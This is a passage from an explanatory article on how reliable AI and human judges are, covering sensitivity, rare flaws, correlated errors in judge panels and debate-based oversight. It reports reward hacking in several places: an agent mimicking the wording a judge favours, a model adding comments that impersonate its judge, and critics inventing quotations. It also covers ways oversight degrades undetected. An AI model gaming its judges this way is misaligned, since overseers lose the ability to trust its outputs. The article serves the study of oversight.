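An LLM judge's errors can have the same effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on those verdicts. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge approved rose from 65% to 91%, and its d' fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the approval rate did not inflate.

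Other models also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges approved an answer only if all three accepted it. After training, the panel approved 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Requiring unanimity therefore didn't remove the judges' shared errors.

The experiment was designed to make this failure easy to see, because the model had to answer without step-by-step reasoning and was usually wrong. When it could reason, 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about nine percentage points. Inflated approval is most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

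A system can also exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because it imitated wording the judge favoured, not because its work improved. Human judges are vulnerable too. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers from a model after it was trained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between a reward model's scores and true quality grows predictably as optimisation continues.

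A judge's consistent error doesn't always do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted some faulty programs. The flaw raised training rewards by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. A model can exploit an error only if it produces answers that benefit from the error often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Approving work when flaws are rare

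Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 code changes written by an AI agent, and 100 of them contain a serious flaw. This table shows how the judge would perform at different levels of sensitivity and two thresholds, assuming its scores for flawed and unflawed changes follow normal curves of equal width.

| d' | Sound changes rejected if the judge catches 90 flaws | Flaws caught if the judge rejects 99 sound changes |
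|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,050 | 9 |
| 2 | 2,340 | 37 |
| 3 | 420 | 75 |
| 4 | 32 | 95 |

With a d' of 1, the judge must reject about 61% of all the changes to catch 90 of the 100 flaws. People who recheck every rejected change will then find one flaw for about every 68 changes they read. If the judge instead rejects only 1% of the sound changes, it will miss 91 of the flaws.

A judge with a d' of 2 would pick the sound change over the flawed one in 92% of forced choices, but at the stricter threshold it still rejects 26 sound changes for every flaw it catches. This problem doesn't show up on a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad items.

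*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases and also overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, so changing its threshold could not have fixed both problems.

Sensitivity may also decline without anyone noticing. Suppose the judge has a d' of 2 and catches 90 flaws, but training then makes flawed changes look more like sound ones, so d' falls to 1. At the same threshold, the judge will catch only 61 flaws. Total rejections will barely change, from about 2,430 to 2,400, so someone who monitored only the rejection rate would probably miss the decline. To detect it, the developer would have to keep testing the judge on recent outputs with known flaws.

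### When a weak judge is good enough

A developer can use a judge that is often wrong about individual answers to find out which of two systems is better on average, because random errors cancel out over many prompts. Under the model used for best-of-n selection, a judge with a correlation of r needs 1/r² times as many prompts as a perfect judge. For an r of 0.27, that is about 14 times as many, which may be cheap with an LLM judge. The lawyers in JudgmentBench similarly produced a good ranking from many unreliable choices.

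Using more prompts helps only if the judge's errors don't favour one system. If one system writes longer answers and the judge overvalues length, more prompts can make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Landesberg accepts that overall correlations can be suitable for comparing systems, but warns that bias can distort the results.

The experiments with random rewards also support the use of weak judges, but less strongly than they seem to. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the software tests with real LLM judges, the model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at only 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the judge's ratings kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, but the second looks more like a model exploiting a consistent error in the judge than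 one learning slowly from random errors.

Judgment matters less when a program can check the work. The proof checker Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to decide whether the argument is convincing. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that this statement expresses the intended problem. Someone still has to judge whether the statement matches the problem, although checking a short statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

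Other mechanical checks are less complete. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker found incorrect code that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Answer checkers for maths almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. These rejections are fairly harmless in training if a model can learn to write answers in a form the checker accepts.

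Much of the work people want from AI has no such check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

Weak judges may be one cause of this gap, because developers can train a model much more easily when they can reliably tell which attempts succeeded. The length of open-ended tasks and a lack of good examples could also contribute. If weak judges are an important cause, progress on proofs and tested code won't necessarily carry over to research papers. For papers, a developer would need expert verdicts even to measure the judge's sensitivity.

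## Can selecting, combining or assisting judges make them more discriminating?

A developer whose judge is too weak can look for a better one. Food companies routinely screen volunteers for tasting panels, because many turn out to be poor tasters.

### Screening tasters and annotators

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (1993) advises a company that needs a panel of 10 to recruit 40 people and select 20. Candidates take tests for impairments such as colour blindness, for sensitivity to tastes and smells, and for the ability to describe what they notice. Its replacement, ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2012), also calls for regular checks that assessors still meet the criteria.

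Some panels screen candidates mainly for consistency. *Sensory Profile and Preliminary Acceptability of Fructose Syrup Produced from Yacon Extract* reduced 38 experienced candidates to 12 by having each rate a reference syrup three times and dropping those whose ratings varied too much or were too far from the group's. A candidate could meet both criteria without being able to tell two syrups apart.

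Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, proposed a test in which a judge must give similar awards to glasses of the same wine. They calculated how likely a judge would be to pass by luck, depending on how many neighbouring awards count as similar. If a judge picks awards for three identical glasses at random from no award, bronze, silver and gold, all three awards will match 6% of the time and fall within two neighbouring awards 34% of the time. If two neighbouring awards count as similar, the test therefore needs several sets of glasses, and only about 1% of guessers would pass four sets in a row.

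Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had long professional experience. But a judge who gave every wine a silver medal would also pass. An organiser should therefore also include pairs with a known difference, such as a sound wine and the same wine with a fault added.

Researchers who hire people to judge AI outputs often screen them less directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a pool from the recruitment site Prolific that was filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required a 95% approval rate on Prolific, which suited their purpose because they wanted non-experts. But an approval rate mainly shows that clients accepted a person's past work, and those clients may not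 have checked whether the person could tell good answers from bad ones.

LLM judges are easier to screen because they can quickly judge hundreds of pairs with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes judges share.

### When the best scorer is the luckiest

Suppose 50 annotators all have a true success rate of 60%, and a developer tests each of them on 50 pairs. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the top scorer will get about 75%. On a second set of pairs, the same person will get 60% on average.

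Real annotators differ in ability, so selection usually helps. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 60%, the top scorer will get about 79% on the first test and 67% on the second. The developer has found a better judge than average, but the first score greatly overstated that judge's ability.

The second score is a fair estimate only if the developer doesn't use it to choose again. If five finalists take the second test and the developer hires the one who scores highest, that score will also be somewhat too high.

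Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, guarded against this problem. They trained a system to predict which of ten LLM judges would be reliable on each item, chose its settings on one set of data, and tested it on a held-out set. The panels it selected matched human ratings better than single judges or fixed panels did, and performance peaked with five to eight judges. However, the system learned which judges agree with people, so it would also favour judges that share people's mistakes.

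Wine competitions usually give medals after a single test. Bodington (2017), in *Disentangling Wine Judges’ Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, used repeated samples of the same wine to show that medals based on judges' long-run average ratings would differ.

### What a vote can add

A developer who can't find one good judge may be able to combine several weak ones. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority verdict will be right 73% of the time. Voting doesn't help if each judge is right 50% of the time, and if each is right 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy to 27%.

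A vote doesn't record how strongly each judge prefers an answer. If the nine judges give graded scores instead, averaging them cuts the noise to a third and triples d' from 0.36 to 1.07, so the panel is right 78% of the time. Averaging makes the panel more sensitive, whereas a rule such as requiring unanimous approval also makes it stricter.

These gains shrink when judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ, then n judges provide about as much information as

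n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is the number of judges divided by the design effect. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are worth only two.

| Correlation between errors | Nine judges are worth | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 61% |

(Each judge is right 60% of the time. The last column assumes that difficulty varies between items as in the beta-binomial model.)

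### How much do judges' errors overlap?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items from the dataset MNLI, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% for a simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

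Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on RewardBench, where the labels don't come from a vote. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

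| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Luck slightly inflates the figures in the last column, because Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels used to score it. If all nine judges were equally able, the luckiest would gain at most about 2 points, so luck can't explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a developer has to compare judges on the task they will perform.

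Kohli also estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three language datasets. Part of this advantage comes from the method, because the human answers also determined the gold labels, so a mistake most people made would count as correct.

People's errors overlap too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences written by an AI. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

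Stronger LLM judges seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the 400 RewardBench 2 pairs, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more than their individual average of 92%. A majority vote of three equally accurate independent judges would have been right 98% of the time.

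However, wrong labels can make accurate judges look as if they share errors. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 3% of the pairs. The judges' measured accuracy will be about 92%, and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.59. Both figures are close to those measured for the real judges, so wrong labels could account for most of the overlap in their errors. Rechecking the pairs on which all three judges disagreed with the label would show whether they do. Label errors matter much less for weak judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber them. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels for ten judges built from small open models, the correlation only moved from 0.21 to 0.23.

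Adding judges that make different mistakes doesn't always make a panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models and five small open models to the three strong judges, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.4 independent judges to 3.8, but its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. On the safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, however, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.3%. The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges measures only how independent they are, not how accurate, so judges who answered at random would get a perfect score.

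Letting judges discuss a case can undo the benefit of having several. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and judges in the majority 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But in panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because of the planted beliefs, these figures are better evidence of conformity than of how accurate such panels would normally be.

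### Critiques and debates

Giving judges a correct answer to compare with is often the most effective help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had one and were rarely wrong, but someone must already know the answer. More time may also help human judges, though the evidence from JudgmentBench's lawyers is only a correlation.

When nobody has the answer, another AI can look for faults. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that early successes often came from tests in which the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Results were weaker when the judge could see everything.

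In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, the judge could see everything. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, compared with having only the first model defend its answer to the judge. In those three, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points while false rejections stayed about the same, so the judges had become more sensitive and not just stricter. For example, if a judge approves 90% of correct answers and its false approvals fall from 30% to 21%, its d' rises from 1.8 to 2.1. By contrast, the longer accounts of checking in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' restaurant study mostly just made overseers more suspicious.

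Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message rather than from later rounds of argument. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

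Where the critic helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict alone. The judge is still useful if the developer doesn't trust the critic, but these critics had no incentive to deceive.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that earned more when the judge rejected the solutions they criticised. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model was trained to solve maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's verdicts became steadily less related to whether the solutions were correct, and the model's accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for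 much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by how well its verdicts correlated with the truth, so a judge that had started to reject everything would have done badly. In early runs without a word limit, the critics wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, critics still invented quotations and the judge often believed them.

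Debate may help people more than it helps some models. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which was the false one half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below chance. They would have reached 50% if reading the debate had only made them drop their beliefs and guess. The percentages imply a group of 92, which gives the 57.6% a standard error of about 5 points, so it isn't clearly above guessing. Better evidence comes from other participants, who improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, but didn't improve further after discussing it in groups. Majority voting also added little.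 Individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and groups 62.5%, or 65.3% when confident members' votes counted for more.

Reading the same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of LLM judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Every test was a forced choice, so a change in approval threshold can't explain the differences. Gemma apparently lost nearly all its ability to pick the true statement.

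### Help that misleads

People who get advice from an AI may follow it when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this with an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of sentences overall. They gave people the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of these. They then varied what people saw of the AI's work.

Search results and quotations from sources helped most. When the AI's verdict, which people weren't shown, was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. People who saw a verdict could copy it instead of assessing the quotations.

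Taking the AI's verdict when it was confident, and the majority verdict of unassisted people otherwise, gave the right answer 89.3% of the time. When people were shown quotations, this rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the combined figure reached 90.3% with unassisted people in a later round. By then, quotations no longer helped, and people did worse when shown the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these sentences, so all the combined figures are probably slightly too high.

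Other studies find a similar pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but gave no significant gain when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers of court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. The AI did better than unassisted people on every legal requirement, so following it usually helped. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared more structured forms of help with letting people question the model they were judging, and found no overall advantage in either of its two studies.

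When people judge with an AI's help, their accuracy doesn't show whether they have become better judges or are copying the AI. A tester can find out by planting errors in the AI's advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then rated them again with scores from an AI. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, some too high and some too low, and left 80 correct scores as a comparison. An expert who copied the AI would accept all 106 scores, while one who distrusted it would reject correct scores as well as wrong ones.

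### Testing judges on work no expert can grade

Eventually a judge may face work that no available expert can grade. Researchers simulate this with tasks that are hard for the judge but whose answers they know. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve only 67% of the maths problems itself, so the model it supervised became better than the judge. The researchers could still measure the judge's errors because they had the answers.

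However, the two models differed only modestly in ability and had similar designs and training. Kenton and colleagues warn that people supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways, and that persuasive nonsense may be harder to spot in tasks without a definite answer.

Testers can also damage the work here, as in the tests of LLM judges described earlier. Even if nobody can say whether a long scientific argument is sound, a tester can reverse one step so that it contradicts the argument's own data. The damaged version is almost certainly worse, so the tester gets a gold label without grading the argument. But a judge who passes this test may still miss a capable system's own errors, which are likely to be subtler than any the tester knows how to plant.

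Identical pairs and order swaps also need no expert, but they can only show that a judge is bad. The remaining option is to measure how sensitivity changes as the gap between judge and system widens, and extrapolate. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The extrapolation assumes that this decline continues smoothly, and would fail if a stronger system began to make a kind of error that the judge couldn't detect.
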